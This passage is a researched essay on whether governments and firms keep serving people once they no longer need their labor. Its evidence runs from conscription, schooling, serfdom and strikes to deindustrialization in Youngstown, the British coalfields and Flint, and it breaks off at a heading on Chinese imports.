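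Ticchi and Vindigni support the theory with historical examples, which are hard to interpret. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to all men over 21 and to men as young as 19 who had served in the war. But it also gave the vote to most women over 30, who hadn't fought, although many had done war work, and politicians had just watched a revolution in Russia. Being needed as a soldier, like being needed as a worker, also does little for people who can't refuse. The Soviet Union later raised one of the largest armies in history without giving its soldiers any real say in government, motivating them partly through fear of the invader and partly by punishing those who retreated.

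The decline of mass armies offers a rough test of what happens when governments stop needing people in one particular way. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973 and France ended peacetime conscription about three decades later, and neither took the vote away from anyone. But the top rate of American income tax fell from 70% in 1973 to 28% in 1988. Other changes contributed to that fall, including slower growth and a turn against high taxes, but the pattern is what Scheve and Stasavage would expect. Voting rights survived the end of the draft better than the high tax rates that the need for soldiers had helped to produce. Both governments still needed people's work and taxes, so we can't tell from these cases whether voting rights would survive if governments no longer needed people at all.

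### Why states built schools

The history of primary education suggests that many governments built schools for some reason other than to get educated workers. Writers who predict an "intelligence curse" expect governments to neglect schools once they stop needing such workers, which assumes that governments built schools to get them.

In *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021), the political scientist Agustina Paglayan examined 109 countries over 200 years. States typically began to run primary schools almost a century before they became democratic, and in three-quarters of the countries, most children had access to primary school before democratization. On average, democratization made little or no difference to enrollment, though it did increase enrollment in the minority of countries where most children had previously lacked access.

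So voters didn't create most primary school systems. Employers' need for skills is also a doubtful explanation. Prussia ordered children to attend school in 1763, when it was still overwhelmingly agricultural. England had the world's most advanced industry, but Parliament didn't set up a national system of elementary schools until 1870.

Paglayan argues that rulers often wanted schools to teach obedience. In *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), she found that governments in Europe and Latin America tended to expand primary education after civil wars made them afraid of their own people. Chile's central government did so after a civil war in 1859, especially in the provinces that had rebelled. It hoped that lessons in morality and respect for authority would prevent another uprising. Sultan Said also feared rebellion but reached the opposite conclusion about schools, so fear alone doesn't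 determine what a ruler will do.

The pattern may also depend on whether the government has money. Eibl and Hertog estimate that since 1950, threats to the central government have raised primary enrollment in oil-rich countries but lowered it by about 6 percentage points in others. They consider their results for primary schools the least reliable.

More evidence supports the need for skills as an explanation of later schooling. In *Das Human-Kapital* (2006), the economists Oded Galor and Omer Moav studied how members of Parliament voted on the Education Act of 1902, which expanded secondary education in England and Wales. Members from areas whose industries used more skilled labor were more likely to support it. Galor and Moav argue that factory owners backed public schooling because they couldn't make full use of new machinery without educated workers.

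If both explanations are right, automation would threaten secondary schools and universities more than primary schools. A government that no longer needed engineers would have less reason to train them, but it might still want children to learn obedience. It would then keep running primary schools, which most parents value, for reasons that have little to do with what parents want.

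## Evidence from workers who could stop production

Economies have often depended on workers who had no say in how they were treated. In 1860, American slaveowners held nearly 4 million people in slavery, and the cotton those people grew made up more than half of the country's exports. Southern politicians boasted that Britain's mills would stop without it. But the law and armed patrols kept the people who grew it from leaving.

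During the Civil War, it became easier for enslaved people to stop working for planters once Union armies came close enough to run to. In *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois argued that perhaps half a million of them took part in a general strike by leaving the plantations and taking their labor to the Union side. About 180,000 Black men served in the Union army. Abolition followed, and then the vote for Black men. But from about 1890, after the federal government had stopped enforcing Black workers' rights, Southern states took the vote away, even though planters still relied on those workers to pick their cotton.

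Migrants in the Gulf states are a present-day case. Foreigners make up about 95% of Qatar's workforce, so the country could hardly function without them. Under the *kafala* system, a migrant's right to stay depends on a sponsor, usually the employer, and a worker who walks out risks deportation. In August 2022, three months before the soccer World Cup, at least 60 workers blocked a road in Doha over months of unpaid wages. The authorities detained some protesters and deported several. Qatar needed these workers as a group, but recruiters could easily find replacements in South Asia for any one of them.

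A legal reform in the United Arab Emirates helps separate the effect of being needed from the effect of being able to leave. From 2011, migrants whose contracts had ended could move to a new employer without the old one's permission. In *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (2016), Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang found that the reform raised the earnings of migrants already in the country by more than 10%. Employers needed these workers about as much just before the reform as just after it, so the gain came from their new ability to leave. The workers gained no vote and no right to strike. Employers also wanted fewer new recruits after the reform and paid them less.

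### Why employers may coerce scarce workers

*The Causes of Slavery* (Domar 1969) argues that a shortage of workers can lead to serfdom, even though competition among employers ought to help the workers. If good land is so plentiful that any family can start a farm, a landowner who wants to hire people must pay them at least what they could earn on their own farms, which leaves nothing for the landowner. Domar concluded that a farming society can have any two of free land, free peasants, and landowners who live off other people's work, but never all three. The American North had free land and free farmers, so it had few idle landowners. A government that wants landowners like these where land is plentiful has to stop the peasants from moving.

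From the middle of the fifteenth century, Russia fought long wars that it couldn't pay for out of taxes, so it gave soldiers land to live off. When conquests opened better soil to the south and east, peasants left the center of the country, and landowners there competed for those who remained. The government responded by gradually taking away the peasants' right to move, and peasants who had been free before 1550 were serfs a century later. Even in the early nineteenth century, a Russian landowner's standing depended more on how many peasants he owned than on how much land he had.

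In Domar's less familiar account of how serfdom ends, wages fall as the population grows and land runs short, until a free worker costs little more than a serf. Owning people then becomes pointless, and serfs become free "provided they stay poor". If that is right, people whose work has lost its value would have less to fear from forced labor but no more leverage than before.

Domar admitted that the theory couldn't predict what a government would do, and that it failed for England, where serfdom didn't return after the Black Death made workers scarce. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) offers a model that allows for both outcomes. An employer decides how much to spend on coercion and offers a worker a contract. Coercion includes guards and guns, but also confiscating identity documents, hiring strikebreakers and securing friendly courts. Let V be the value of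 the work if it succeeds, U what the worker could get elsewhere, and g the harm the employer can do to a worker who refuses. Refusing is worth U − g to the worker, so more coercion lets the employer offer a worse deal.

The employer pays wages only when the work succeeds, and harder work succeeds more often. Coercion therefore saves more in wages when the worker is working hard. When the gap between V and U is wide, the employer wants more effort and uses more coercion to get it. A scarcity of workers raises V, because less grain reaches the market and its price rises, but it also raises U, because other employers bid more for workers. The table gives an invented example.

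| | V, value of successful work | U, worker's outside option | Gap | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | 10 | 4 | 6 | |
| Shortage, with few other employers | 14 | 5 | 9 | Rises |
| Shortage, with towns that want workers | 14 | 9 | 5 | Falls |

In this model, employers coerce their most productive workers hardest. Workers therefore have reason to neglect skills that help their current employer and to learn ones that would help them leave. Being needed makes treatment worse for people who can't leave, whereas in the exit game of Clark and colleagues it only fails to help them.

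After emancipation in 1838, planters in the British West Indies lobbied governments to evict and jail people who farmed small plots without a title, apparently to close off the main alternative to plantation work. Dippel, Greif and Trefler, in *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, studied 14 sugar colonies from 1838 to 1913 and found that where planters lost power, fewer people went to jail and farm wages rose.

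Good evidence also supports Domar's side of the argument. Klein and Ogilvie examined more than 11,000 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. They found that, on balance, lords demanded more forced labor where there was more land per worker. National politics can't explain the difference because all the villages had much the same laws, though Klein and Ogilvie accept that politics also shaped serfdom.

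### After the Black Death

Between 1347 and 1351, plague killed between 30% and 60% of Europe's people. Wages rose and serfdom faded in western Europe, but lords in much of eastern Europe imposed harsher serfdom over the following centuries. The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that a fall in population can't explain both results. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's explanation for the difference is that western peasants could leave for towns, according to *Contagious Coercion* (2023), a study of serfdom in the Baltics.

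*Political Competition and Economic Divergence* finds that construction and manufacturing in eastern German cities fell by a third after the plague, relative to earlier trends and to western German cities. Western cities also gained more self-government, while eastern ones did not. So the lords' power in the east may have partly caused the lack of jobs in towns there, as well as resulting from it.

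Daniel Gingerich and Jan Vogler suggest in *Pandemics and Political Development* (2021) that the number of deaths mattered more. Lords could hold wages down only if they agreed not to poach each other's peasants. Such an agreement could survive a few deaths, but when half the workers died, a lord who poached might save his harvest while his neighbors' crops rotted, so the agreement broke down and lords had to start paying. Domar had made a similar guess about England, where estates lost different shares of their peasants and their owners therefore wanted different laws.

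Gingerich and Vogler scored each part of the German lands by how many severe plague outbreaks had occurred nearby. Among 325 towns, those with more exposure were more likely to have introduced elections for mayors or councils by 1500, although the result is weaker after accounting for other differences between towns. In the 1871 election, districts with one standard deviation more exposure had a vote share 11 to 14 percentage points lower for the Conservative Party, which defended the aristocracy and rejected popular democracy. In July 1932, the same difference in exposure was associated with a Nazi vote share 3 to 9 points lower.

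If Gingerich and Vogler are right, the contrast between east and west is less puzzling than Brenner thought, because the plague was much milder in the German east. But it may only look milder because eastern towns left fewer records of it. Neighboring districts also share religion, soil and rulers, which could have shaped their politics over five centuries. The pattern holds when Gingerich and Vogler test many alternative explanations, including Prussian rule and the share of Catholics. Still, the plague's link to town elections by 1500 is more reliable than its link to votes for Hitler.

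Some evidence suggests that being needed can lead to lasting political rights if workers become so scarce that employers can't stay united against them. According to *Landowners and Democracy*, landowners in nineteenth-century Germany who were short of labor lost more than others by bullying their workers at elections, which seems to have made them more likely to support the secret ballot.

### Strikes and the spread of democracy

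Industrial workers could stop production by striking, so they had leverage even without emigration or a plague to make labor scarce. The sociologist Adaner Usmani argues that this is how poor people won democracy. Owners influence governments without organizing, because each can withhold investment and governments need a healthy economy. Workers have to act together to do comparable damage, which is easier in a large factory or a rail yard than on scattered farms.

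Usmani tested the argument in a 2018 article and summarized it in Marxist Sociology's *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (2019). The article measures workers' capacity to disrupt the economy by the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing, mining, construction and transport. Across dozens of countries and much of the modern period, democracy increased as this share grew. Strong landlords held democracy back, partly because many relied on forced labor and partly because they couldn't move their land abroad. Usmani presents this explanation, based on workers' position in the economy, as a rival to Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, which credits the danger of a sudden revolt.

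Employment in industry is a rough measure of workers' ability to disrupt it. Industrial growth also brings cities, newspapers and labor parties, any of which could help democracy even without strikes. Workers in key industries are also well placed to join a revolt, so the measure can't fully separate the two theories.

*Who Revolts?* (Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig, 2019) recorded which social groups dominated each major movement against a government in about 150 countries from 1900 to 2006. Movements dominated by industrial workers led to democracy more often than any other kind, and more often than having no mass movement at all. The evidence for the urban middle class was mixed, and peasant movements rarely brought democracy (*We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries*). The link was stronger in urban societies and in more recent decades.

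The failure of peasant movements fits the idea that governments respond to people whose work they need. *Pillars of Protest*, a report for Norway's development agency, notes that many peasants grew food mainly for themselves, so governments hardly noticed when they stopped work. But industrial workers differ from peasants in other ways. The report finds that 69% of movements dominated by workers were nonviolent, compared with 25% of those led by peasants. Workers also had unions, which could outlast a single demonstration. In Tunisia in 2011, unions coordinated protests across many places and industries, while Egyptian activists relied more on crowds that gathered after Friday prayers. Tunisia became a democracy for about a decade, and Egypt's army took power again in 2013.

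Students are the most useful comparison, because a government can do without their labor for months. Research reviewed in *Pillars of Protest* finds that student movements are also more likely than others to succeed, apparently because they are usually peaceful. So a group can help bring down a government without being able to stop production. The success of any mass movement also depends on when it happens. *Only a Moment in Time* (Dahl et al., 2026) shows that the link between mass protest and democratic transitions has changed more over time than the links between those transitions and other commonly cited causes.

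Strikes could win voting rights in Belgium, but not reliably. In April 1893, parliament rejected universal male suffrage, and the Belgian Workers' Party called a general strike. Within a week, parliament gave every adult man a vote, with extra votes for men who had property or education, and the electorate grew tenfold. In 1902, workers struck again, in larger numbers, to end the extra votes. The government refused, and the strike collapsed in about a week, even though Belgian industry needed its workers just as much as it had in 1893.

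South Africa's mines had long needed Black workers, but those workers gained real leverage only when they could organize. A wave of strikes began in Durban in 1973, and in 1979 the government legalized Black unions, hoping to control them. By the mid-1980s the unions were large enough to organize national strikes. Elisabeth Wood argues in *Forging Democracy from Below* (2000) that strikes and unrest, along with foreign sanctions, made business so unprofitable that owners began to press for a settlement. All adults could vote for the first time in the 1994 election.

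### Coal miners and oil workers

In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the historian Timothy Mitchell argues that coal gave workers unusual power in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Nearly all the energy for cities and factories came from a few coalfields and traveled along a few railroad lines and through a few ports. Miners also worked underground in small groups, where managers couldn't easily watch them. In the United States between 1881 and 1905, they went on strike about three times as often as the average worker in major industries. By joining with railroad and dock workers, miners could threaten to shut down a whole country, and Mitchell thinks this helped them win the vote, pensions and safer work.

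Oil weakened the coal miners' power. Producing it takes fewer workers, who work above ground near their supervisors, and it moves by pipeline and tanker, so companies can often route it around a strike. Mitchell argues that American officials encouraged western Europe to switch from coal to oil after the Second World War partly to weaken the miners.

Peyman Jafari, a historian of Iran, shows in *Linkages of Oil and Politics* (2019) that oil workers could be very powerful too. In the autumn of 1978, strikes in Iran's oil industry cut production from about 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million, and the shah fled in January 1979. On this view, workers' power depended on how they organized and on the political crisis around them, as well as on the fuel they handled.

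The Iranian strikes are a serious problem for any claim that oil workers are weak by nature. They also weaken the link between disruption and democracy, because the new Islamic Republic took control of the councils that the strikers had set up and gave Iranians little power to remove their rulers. Coal doesn't guarantee democracy either, since China now burns more than half of the world's supply. Mitchell's main insight still holds despite these cases: a small group of workers can have great leverage if everything has to pass through it, and employers can reduce that leverage by redesigning the system, without replacing every worker.

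### Unions and representation where people already vote

In democracies, unions may make governments more responsive to poorer people even when nobody is on strike. *Reducing Unequal Representation* (Michael Becher and Daniel Stegmueller, 2021) compares how members of the US House voted with what richer and poorer people in their districts wanted, as estimated from the survey answers of 223,000 Americans. Members generally followed the rich more closely, but where union membership was one standard deviation higher, they were about 6 to 8 percentage points more responsive to the poor. In districts with strong unions, rich and poor had roughly equal influence.

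Places with strong unions may have other traditions that favor the poor. Becher and Stegmueller allowed for differences in local economies and institutions. They also found similar results when they used history and geography to predict where unions would be strong.

American unions usually have to represent everyone in a workplace that votes for a union. "Right-to-work" laws let workers refuse to pay for this representation, which leaves unions with less money and fewer members. James Feigenbaum, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and Vanessa Williamson compared neighboring counties on either side of state borders in *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box* (2018). After a state passed such a law, the Democratic share of the presidential vote fell by about 3.5 percentage points and turnout fell by 2 to 3 points. Fewer people from working-class jobs won seats in state legislatures, and state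 policy became more conservative.

A right-to-work law doesn't change how much employers need their workers. So these results show the value of organization and formal power, because unions tell people about elections, get them to vote, and fund candidates. The results fit poorly with the view that governments respond to workers only because production depends on them.

Still, unions could recruit these voters because they had jobs. Work brought people with similar interests together in one place, and regular dues from their wages funded an organization that could lobby all year. In *Democracy and Work* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholars Alan Bogg and Cynthia Estlund add that collective bargaining gave workers a kind of civic respect. They worry that people without fair ways to press their interests at work may turn to leaders who care less about democracy. People without jobs would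 need another way to organize, which Social Security recipients seem to have found.

### What strikes win from firms

American workers now rarely test how much employers need them. The United States had more than 200 strikes and lockouts involving at least 1,000 workers in every year of the 1970s, but only five in 2009. Annual counts have been higher since then, but still far below those of the 1970s.

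Strikes also seem to raise pay less than they once did. Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers, in *Economic Outcomes of Strikers in an Era of Weak Unions* (2024), found that strikes used to bring higher wages in general, but that strikers have on average gained no clear increase in pay since the early 1980s. Some of those strikes may have succeeded by preventing a pay cut. The unions with the most leverage may also not have needed to strike, as the exit game predicts. Neither possibility explains well why the gains disappeared when they did.

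Many historians date the change to August 1981, when about 13,000 air traffic controllers walked out. They had scarce skills, and the country's airlines depended on them. But federal law banned them from striking, and President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who hadn't joined the strike kept most flights running while the government trained replacements. Private employers then became more willing to replace strikers permanently, a practice the Supreme Court had allowed since 1938.

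The controllers did not lose because of new technology, and the Economic Policy Institute, a research group with close ties to unions, thinks the same is true of American workers generally. Its 2024 paper *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, by Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer, argues that policy weakened workers by letting unions decline and the federal minimum wage lose value. It concludes that strengthening workers' bargaining position would protect them better than policies aimed at AI.

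Labor law probably explains most of the difference in union membership between Canada and the United States, but less of the decline in private firms that both countries share. Employers in the two countries use the same technology, and in the 1960s about 30% of workers in each belonged to unions. The share is still about 30% in Canada, whose labor laws are friendlier to unions, but has fallen to about 10% in the United States. In private firms, it has fallen in both countries, to roughly 15% in Canada and 6% in the United States. Bogg and Estlund link the decline partly to the shift of jobs from factories to offices and services, where workers are harder to organize.

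The institute's argument also assumes that employers still need workers, since a right to strike gives workers little leverage when machines can do their jobs, unless a law or contract keeps the machines out. Dockworkers have won such contracts. Shipping containers eliminated most dock jobs in the second half of the twentieth century, but the remaining workers handle nearly all container cargo. In October 2024, about 45,000 of them closed ports along the American East and Gulf coasts for three days and won a raise of about 62% over six years. Their final contract also restricted automation. This small group has far more leverage than the average striker, and used it to delay being replaced.

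American teachers have gained from strikes for different reasons. In *The Causes and Consequences of U.S. Teacher Strikes* (2024), Melissa Arnold Lyon, Matthew Kraft and Matthew Steinberg studied 772 strikes between 2007 and 2023 and found that they raised teachers' compensation by about 8% on average. Most strikes did little measurable harm to students' test scores. Teachers' leverage therefore seems to have come less from lost learning than from closed schools, parents who needed childcare, and politicians who wanted voters' support. A strike puts pressure on a private employer only by stopping the service it sells.

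### Staff protest at technology companies

Engineers at technology companies have sometimes used their value to employers on behalf of other people. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to use AI to analyze drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. That November, some 20,000 staff walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment, and Google stopped forcing employees to take harassment claims to private arbitration. Such engineers were scarce and could easily find other jobs, so they could credibly threaten to leave.

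When OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Within five days, the board agreed to reinstate him. It had formal power over the company, but the company would have been nearly worthless without its staff. The episode closely matches the exit game, in which an institution gives in to people it depends on because they can credibly threaten to leave. But the staff were defending their boss and the value of their shares, and the public gained no say in what OpenAI did.

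Later protests have mostly achieved less. In April 2024, Google fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with Israel's government, and kept the contract. In February 2025, the company dropped its promise about weapons. Microsoft also fired protesters, but in September 2025 it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using them to store Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft credited the newspaper's reporting, so it is hard to tell how much the employees' protests contributed.

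Companies were less afraid of losing staff by then. Large layoffs began in late 2022, and Google alone cut 12,000 jobs in January 2023. Military contracts had also become more valuable and more respectable in the industry, which would have made managers less willing to give in even to engineers they badly needed.

In February 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging both companies to refuse to let the Pentagon use their AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. Within days, OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon that it said included limits on both uses. The signatories may have influenced those limits, but so may public criticism and the company's own policies. The people whom such limits protect have no leverage over OpenAI themselves, so they depend on employees who are willing to speak for them and whose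 departure would hurt the company.

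## Evidence from places that lost their industry

Deindustrialization is the lasting loss of industrial jobs from a region or country. It is closer than oil wealth to what writers on AI fear, because people who once did essential work are no longer needed for it but keep the same voting rights.

The three views predict different things about places that lost their industry. If institutions respond to people because they need people's work, firms should abandon a place once it stops being profitable, and governments should lose interest as it pays less tax. If Durkheim is right, decades of cooperation leave a sense of duty, so the firm and the country should accept that they owe the place something, at least until the people who shared the work have gone. If votes and law matter more, governments should keep responding wherever residents can swing an election, and firms should do only what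 the law requires. People should then fare worst where they lose control of their government, even if other places have lost more jobs.

A government can respond by sending money, changing its policies, or letting a place run its own affairs. Some places that lost their industry gained one of these while losing another.

### Youngstown's steel mills

Steel dominated Youngstown, Ohio, partly because local employers had kept other industry out. In the 1950s, Henry Ford II proposed a large assembly plant just north of the city. According to Grzesiak's *The Ecumenical Coalition of the Mahoning Valley* (2008), business leaders didn't want to compete with Ford's wages, so they stalled until he took the project elsewhere. This left steelworkers with few other employers to turn to.

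On September 19, 1977, the Lykes Corporation announced without warning that it would close the Campbell Works, which employed about 4,100 people. Within three days, 110,000 people had signed a petition asking for import quotas and looser environmental rules. Five busloads of workers took it to Washington, where the White House turned them away. By the end of 1979, the owners of the area's other big mills had announced closures too. Counts of the steel jobs lost range from 10,000 to 15,000, and total employment in the area fell by about 26% between 1976 and 1982.

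Church leaders and local unions tried to buy the Campbell Works and reopen it under worker and community ownership. They needed a federal loan guarantee of $245 million, which President Carter's administration refused in March 1979. Mahoning County, which includes Youngstown, had given Carter 60.5% of its vote in 1976, more than any other county in Ohio, and he had won the state by only about 11,000 votes (Suddes, in *Jimmy Carter was a great person, but his presidency did no favors*). Since he wanted to be reelected, Carter probably had more reason to help Youngstown than to help most other places.

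The refusal may simply have been a sensible business decision. The request was more than twice the program's $100 million limit, officials found several flaws in the plan, and nobody had built a new blast furnace in the area since 1921. The same program backed a $100 million loan to another steel company, Wheeling-Pittsburgh, for a new rail mill. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Loan Program to Aid Steel Industry Has Been a Lesson* reports that the government later had to put that mill up for sale to recover some of the money.

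But a few months later, the federal government did take a large risk on Chrysler by guaranteeing up to $1.5 billion in loans. Chrysler employed more than 100,000 people across many states. Its rescue fits the view that governments help workers the economy needs, but those workers also had many more votes than Youngstown's.

From 1977, managers at U.S. Steel's two Youngstown mills told workers over a recorded telephone line that the mills' future depended on making a profit. The workers made concessions and raised productivity, and managers spoke of "a complete turnaround". In November 1979, the company announced that it would close both mills. The workers sued, arguing that the mills were profitable because sales covered the direct costs of running them. U.S. Steel also counted the mills' share of expenses such as marketing and management, and the courts accepted its definition of profit.

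At a hearing in February 1980, the trial judge, Thomas Lambros, unexpectedly suggested a much broader claim. He said that "a property right has arisen" from the long relationship between the company and the community, and that U.S. Steel couldn't leave the valley "in a state of waste". But after the trial he ruled against the workers because no existing law recognized such a right.

The federal appeals court agreed. In *Local 1330, United Steel Workers of America v. United States Steel Corporation*, Chief Judge Edwards (1980) called the case "a cry for help from steelworkers and townspeople" but found no authority to make the company keep operating. He wrote that plant closings were a matter for legislatures. The court did send one claim back for trial, on whether U.S. Steel had broken antitrust law by refusing to sell the mills to any buyer with a government subsidy. Under their union contract,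 workers with ten or more years at the company were due eight weeks' severance pay.

Lambros's first statement closely resembles Durkheim's theory. He thought that a company and a town that had depended on each other for most of a century had acquired duties to each other. But the duty had no effect on U.S. Steel, because nobody could enforce it.

Congress was slow to make such duties enforceable. The appeals court attached a 1979 bill to its ruling. The bill would have required up to two years' notice of a closure, a year of payments at 85% of each worker's wage, and compensation to local governments for lost taxes, but it didn't pass. In 1988, Congress required large employers to give 60 days' notice.

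Cities had a stronger legal tool in eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use if they pay for it. In *The Genesis of the Idea of a Community Right to Industrial Property* (1989), Staughton Lynd, a lawyer for the Youngstown workers, describes how activists in nearby Pittsburgh urged the city to take over a large bakery that Nabisco had announced in 1982 it would close. A city council member publicly backed the idea, and Nabisco kept the bakery open. In 1984, New Bedford, Massachusetts, threatened to seize a toolmaking plant unless its owner sold it to a company that would keep it running, and the owner gave in.

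So a firm may respond to people it no longer wants to employ if their government can take something from it. But the threat couldn't make a failing plant profitable. The New Bedford plant went bankrupt three years later. Nine local councils around Pittsburgh set up an authority with the power to take over steel mills, but it could not reopen the blast furnace that had prompted the campaign.

### The British coalfields

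British miners lost much of their leverage before they lost their jobs. Their national strikes in 1972 and 1974 caused power shortages, and the second helped bring down Edward Heath's Conservative government. In February 1981, miners walked out over a plan to close pits, and Margaret Thatcher's government backed down within days because coal stocks were low. It then built up stocks at power stations and prepared to burn more oil.

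When the state-owned coal industry announced more closures in March 1984, most miners went on strike for a year. Most of those in Nottinghamshire kept working, and the country avoided power cuts. The miners went back in March 1985 without winning anything.

The contrast between 1981 and 1984 supports the view that being needed matters. Thatcher faced the same union both times, and miners had the same votes. Britain still got most of its electricity from coal, but by 1984 it could manage without most of its miners for a year. But Thatcher had also won a large majority in 1983, Parliament had restricted picketing, and the union's leaders had divided their members by refusing to hold a national ballot.

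The British coal industry employed 237,000 people in 1980 and closed its last large deep mine in 2015. Steve Fothergill and Christina Beatty showed in 1996 that the job losses of the 1980s and early 1990s hardly appeared in unemployment figures, because many of the men moved onto benefits for people too sick or disabled to work. These paid more than unemployment benefit and didn't require claimants to look for a job. Many miners had real health problems, but most would probably have kept working if the pits had stayed open. Employers filling the remaining jobs passed over less healthy applicants, so incapacity claims spread to people who had never been miners.

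The high rate of incapacity claims has outlasted the miners' working lives. *The State of the Coalfields 2024* (Fothergill, Gore and Leather, 2024) reports that 11.3% of working-age adults in the former coalfields were claiming incapacity benefits in September 2023, compared with 8.1% in Britain as a whole. Official unemployment in the coalfields was 3.7%, slightly below the national average. Including the people on incapacity benefits who would probably have jobs in a stronger economy raises the figure to about 7% of working-age adults.

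These benefits are evidence that law can keep money going to people employers don't need. National rules already entitled miners to help, so nobody had to decide that they deserved it. The payments also suited governments that wanted lower unemployment figures. But claimants had little power to defend their benefits. Beatty and Fothergill estimated in *Hitting the Poorest Places Hardest* (2013) that the welfare cuts of the early 2010s took more per person from older industrial areas than from most of the country.

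Governments also paid to clear pit heaps and build business parks, and jobs returned. The former coalfields gained 220,000 jobs between 2012 and 2022, more than the coal industry had lost since the strike. Warehouses now employ almost as many people there as mining did just before the strike. But the coalfields still have only 57 jobs for every 100 working-age residents, compared with about 75 nationally, and full-time workers there earn 6% to 7% less per hour than average.

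The recovery has depended heavily on whether there was other work nearby. In Maerdy, an isolated village in the South Wales valleys, 38% of working-age adults claim out-of-work benefits. In Aylesham, a pit village in Kent, 14% do, close to the national average. Aylesham has had some well-regarded regeneration projects, but Fothergill and colleagues think it recovered mainly because the Kent coalfield was small and neighboring towns still had jobs. They make a similar point about other small coalfields near growing cities. Jobs elsewhere seem to have helped people more than government attention did.

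That attention has continued, but on a small scale. In June 2026 the government announced £13.5 million for new business premises at six former coalfield sites, half of it from a charitable trust (Murphy (2026), in *Rachel Reeves pledges £13.5 million investment in former industrial heartlands*). That is a little over £2 for each of the 5.75 million people living in the former coalfields.

Retired miners have won much more through their pension fund. When the government privatized the coal industry in 1994, it guaranteed the pensions in return for half of any surplus. The government never had to pay anything in, and the miners' union estimates that its members lost more than £4.4 billion. Labour promised to change this arrangement in its 2024 manifesto. After winning the election, it transferred £1.5 billion to the scheme, raising pensions by 32%.

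Miners expected another £1.2 billion in the October 2026 Budget. Shone (2026) reports in *Will it be settled before I die?* that when it didn't come, Labour MPs from coalfield areas threatened to vote against the government's tax bill. On December 4, the government agreed to hand over the money, worth about £18 a week to the average pension scheme member. HM Treasury's *Chancellor ends ‘decades-long injustice’ for former miners with £1.2bn pension scheme transfer* (2026) justifies the decision as a moral duty to people who "kept the lights on".

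The campaign is a good example of people winning money from a government that no longer needs their work. It fits the view that votes matter, since the pressure came from elected representatives in places where many former miners live. It also fits Gouldner's rule about repaying past help. Neither explains the timing by itself. Miners had made the same moral argument for years, and in 2021 the Conservatives rejected a parliamentary committee's call to give up the government's share, even though they had won many coalfield seats in 2019. The miners also had an unusually strong claim, one their grandchildren in Maerdy lack, because the money came from a fund built up from their own pensions.

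### Emergency managers in Detroit and Flint

Michigan took over the governments of declining cities. A 2011 law let the state appoint an emergency manager who could overrule a city's mayor and council, sell its property and change its union contracts. Voters repealed the law in a November 2012 referendum. Within weeks, legislators passed a similar law and attached spending to it, which protected it from another referendum under the state's constitution.

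Flint grew up around General Motors. The company employed about 80,000 people in the area in the late 1970s and fewer than 10,000 by 2010, and the city lost about half its population. State-appointed managers ran Flint from late 2011 until 2015. In April 2014, to save money, the city stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began using the Flint River. It didn't treat the river water to prevent corrosion, so lead from old pipes got into the water in people's homes. Residents complained almost immediately about the water's color and smell, and about rashes.

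General Motors complained too, because the water was rusting parts at its engine plant. In October 2014 the city let the plant switch to Lake Huron water supplied through a neighboring township. Residents had to keep using river water for another year. In March 2015 the elected council voted 7–1 to stop using the river, but the emergency manager dismissed the vote as "incomprehensible".

The city's quick response to General Motors fits the exit game of Clark and colleagues. The company could take its remaining jobs elsewhere, while many residents owned homes they could hardly sell. But switching one factory to another water supply was also much cheaper than switching the whole city, and the company had rusty parts as evidence.

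The council's vote is better evidence for the importance of formal power. Local representatives tried to do what residents wanted but no longer had the authority. A task force appointed by Governor Rick Snyder found that emergency managers, not local officials, had chosen the river (Michigan Public's *Flint task force report says Gov Snyder relied on bad information*, 2016). It also found that two state agencies had "stubbornly worked to discredit" people who raised concerns (Bridge Michigan's *Flint report offers damning verdict on state emergency manager law*). One of the task force's chairs said the main lesson was that leaders needed to listen to their constituents.

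An obvious explanation for the takeovers is that the cities had run out of money. Detroit had about $18 billion in debts and other obligations when it filed for bankruptcy in July 2013, four months after the governor appointed its manager. Any state would probably have had to intervene. Job losses contributed to the crisis by shrinking the tax base, but other causes included middle-class families moving to the suburbs, local mismanagement, and cuts in the tax revenue that Michigan shared with its cities.

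Race is another explanation. Shawna Lee and colleagues found in a 2016 study that 51% of Michigan's Black residents had lived under an emergency manager at some point between 2008 and 2013, compared with 2.4% of its white residents. Michigan's Civil Rights Commission concluded in 2017 that systemic racism had helped cause Flint's water crisis. It pointed to decades of housing segregation, which kept many Black families in the city as jobs and white residents left.

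Fiscal collapse better explains why the state stepped in. Allen Park, a mostly white suburb of Detroit, also got an emergency manager after a failed investment in a film studio. But segregation helps explain why so many of the cities that ran out of money were mostly Black, and racial prejudice may have made officials more willing to dismiss Flint's complaints. Party politics could have had the same effect, since Flint voted heavily Democratic and Republicans controlled the state government. There are too few cases to separate these causes.

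A place can lose its industry and still govern itself. Youngstown and the British coalfield districts kept their elected councils. But in Michigan, job losses left cities short of money, and they lost power under a state law as a result.

Courts still protected people in both cities to some extent. In Detroit's bankruptcy, most retired city employees outside the police and fire departments lost 4.5% of their pensions and all future increases for inflation, while some of the city's financial creditors lost most of what it owed them. The state and private foundations contributed several hundred million dollars to limit the pension cuts. Flint's residents sued, and in 2021 a court approved a settlement of $626 million, nearly all of it from the state. The money came years after the damage, and courts dismissed the criminal cases against Snyder and other senior officials.

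### American districts hit by Chinese imports

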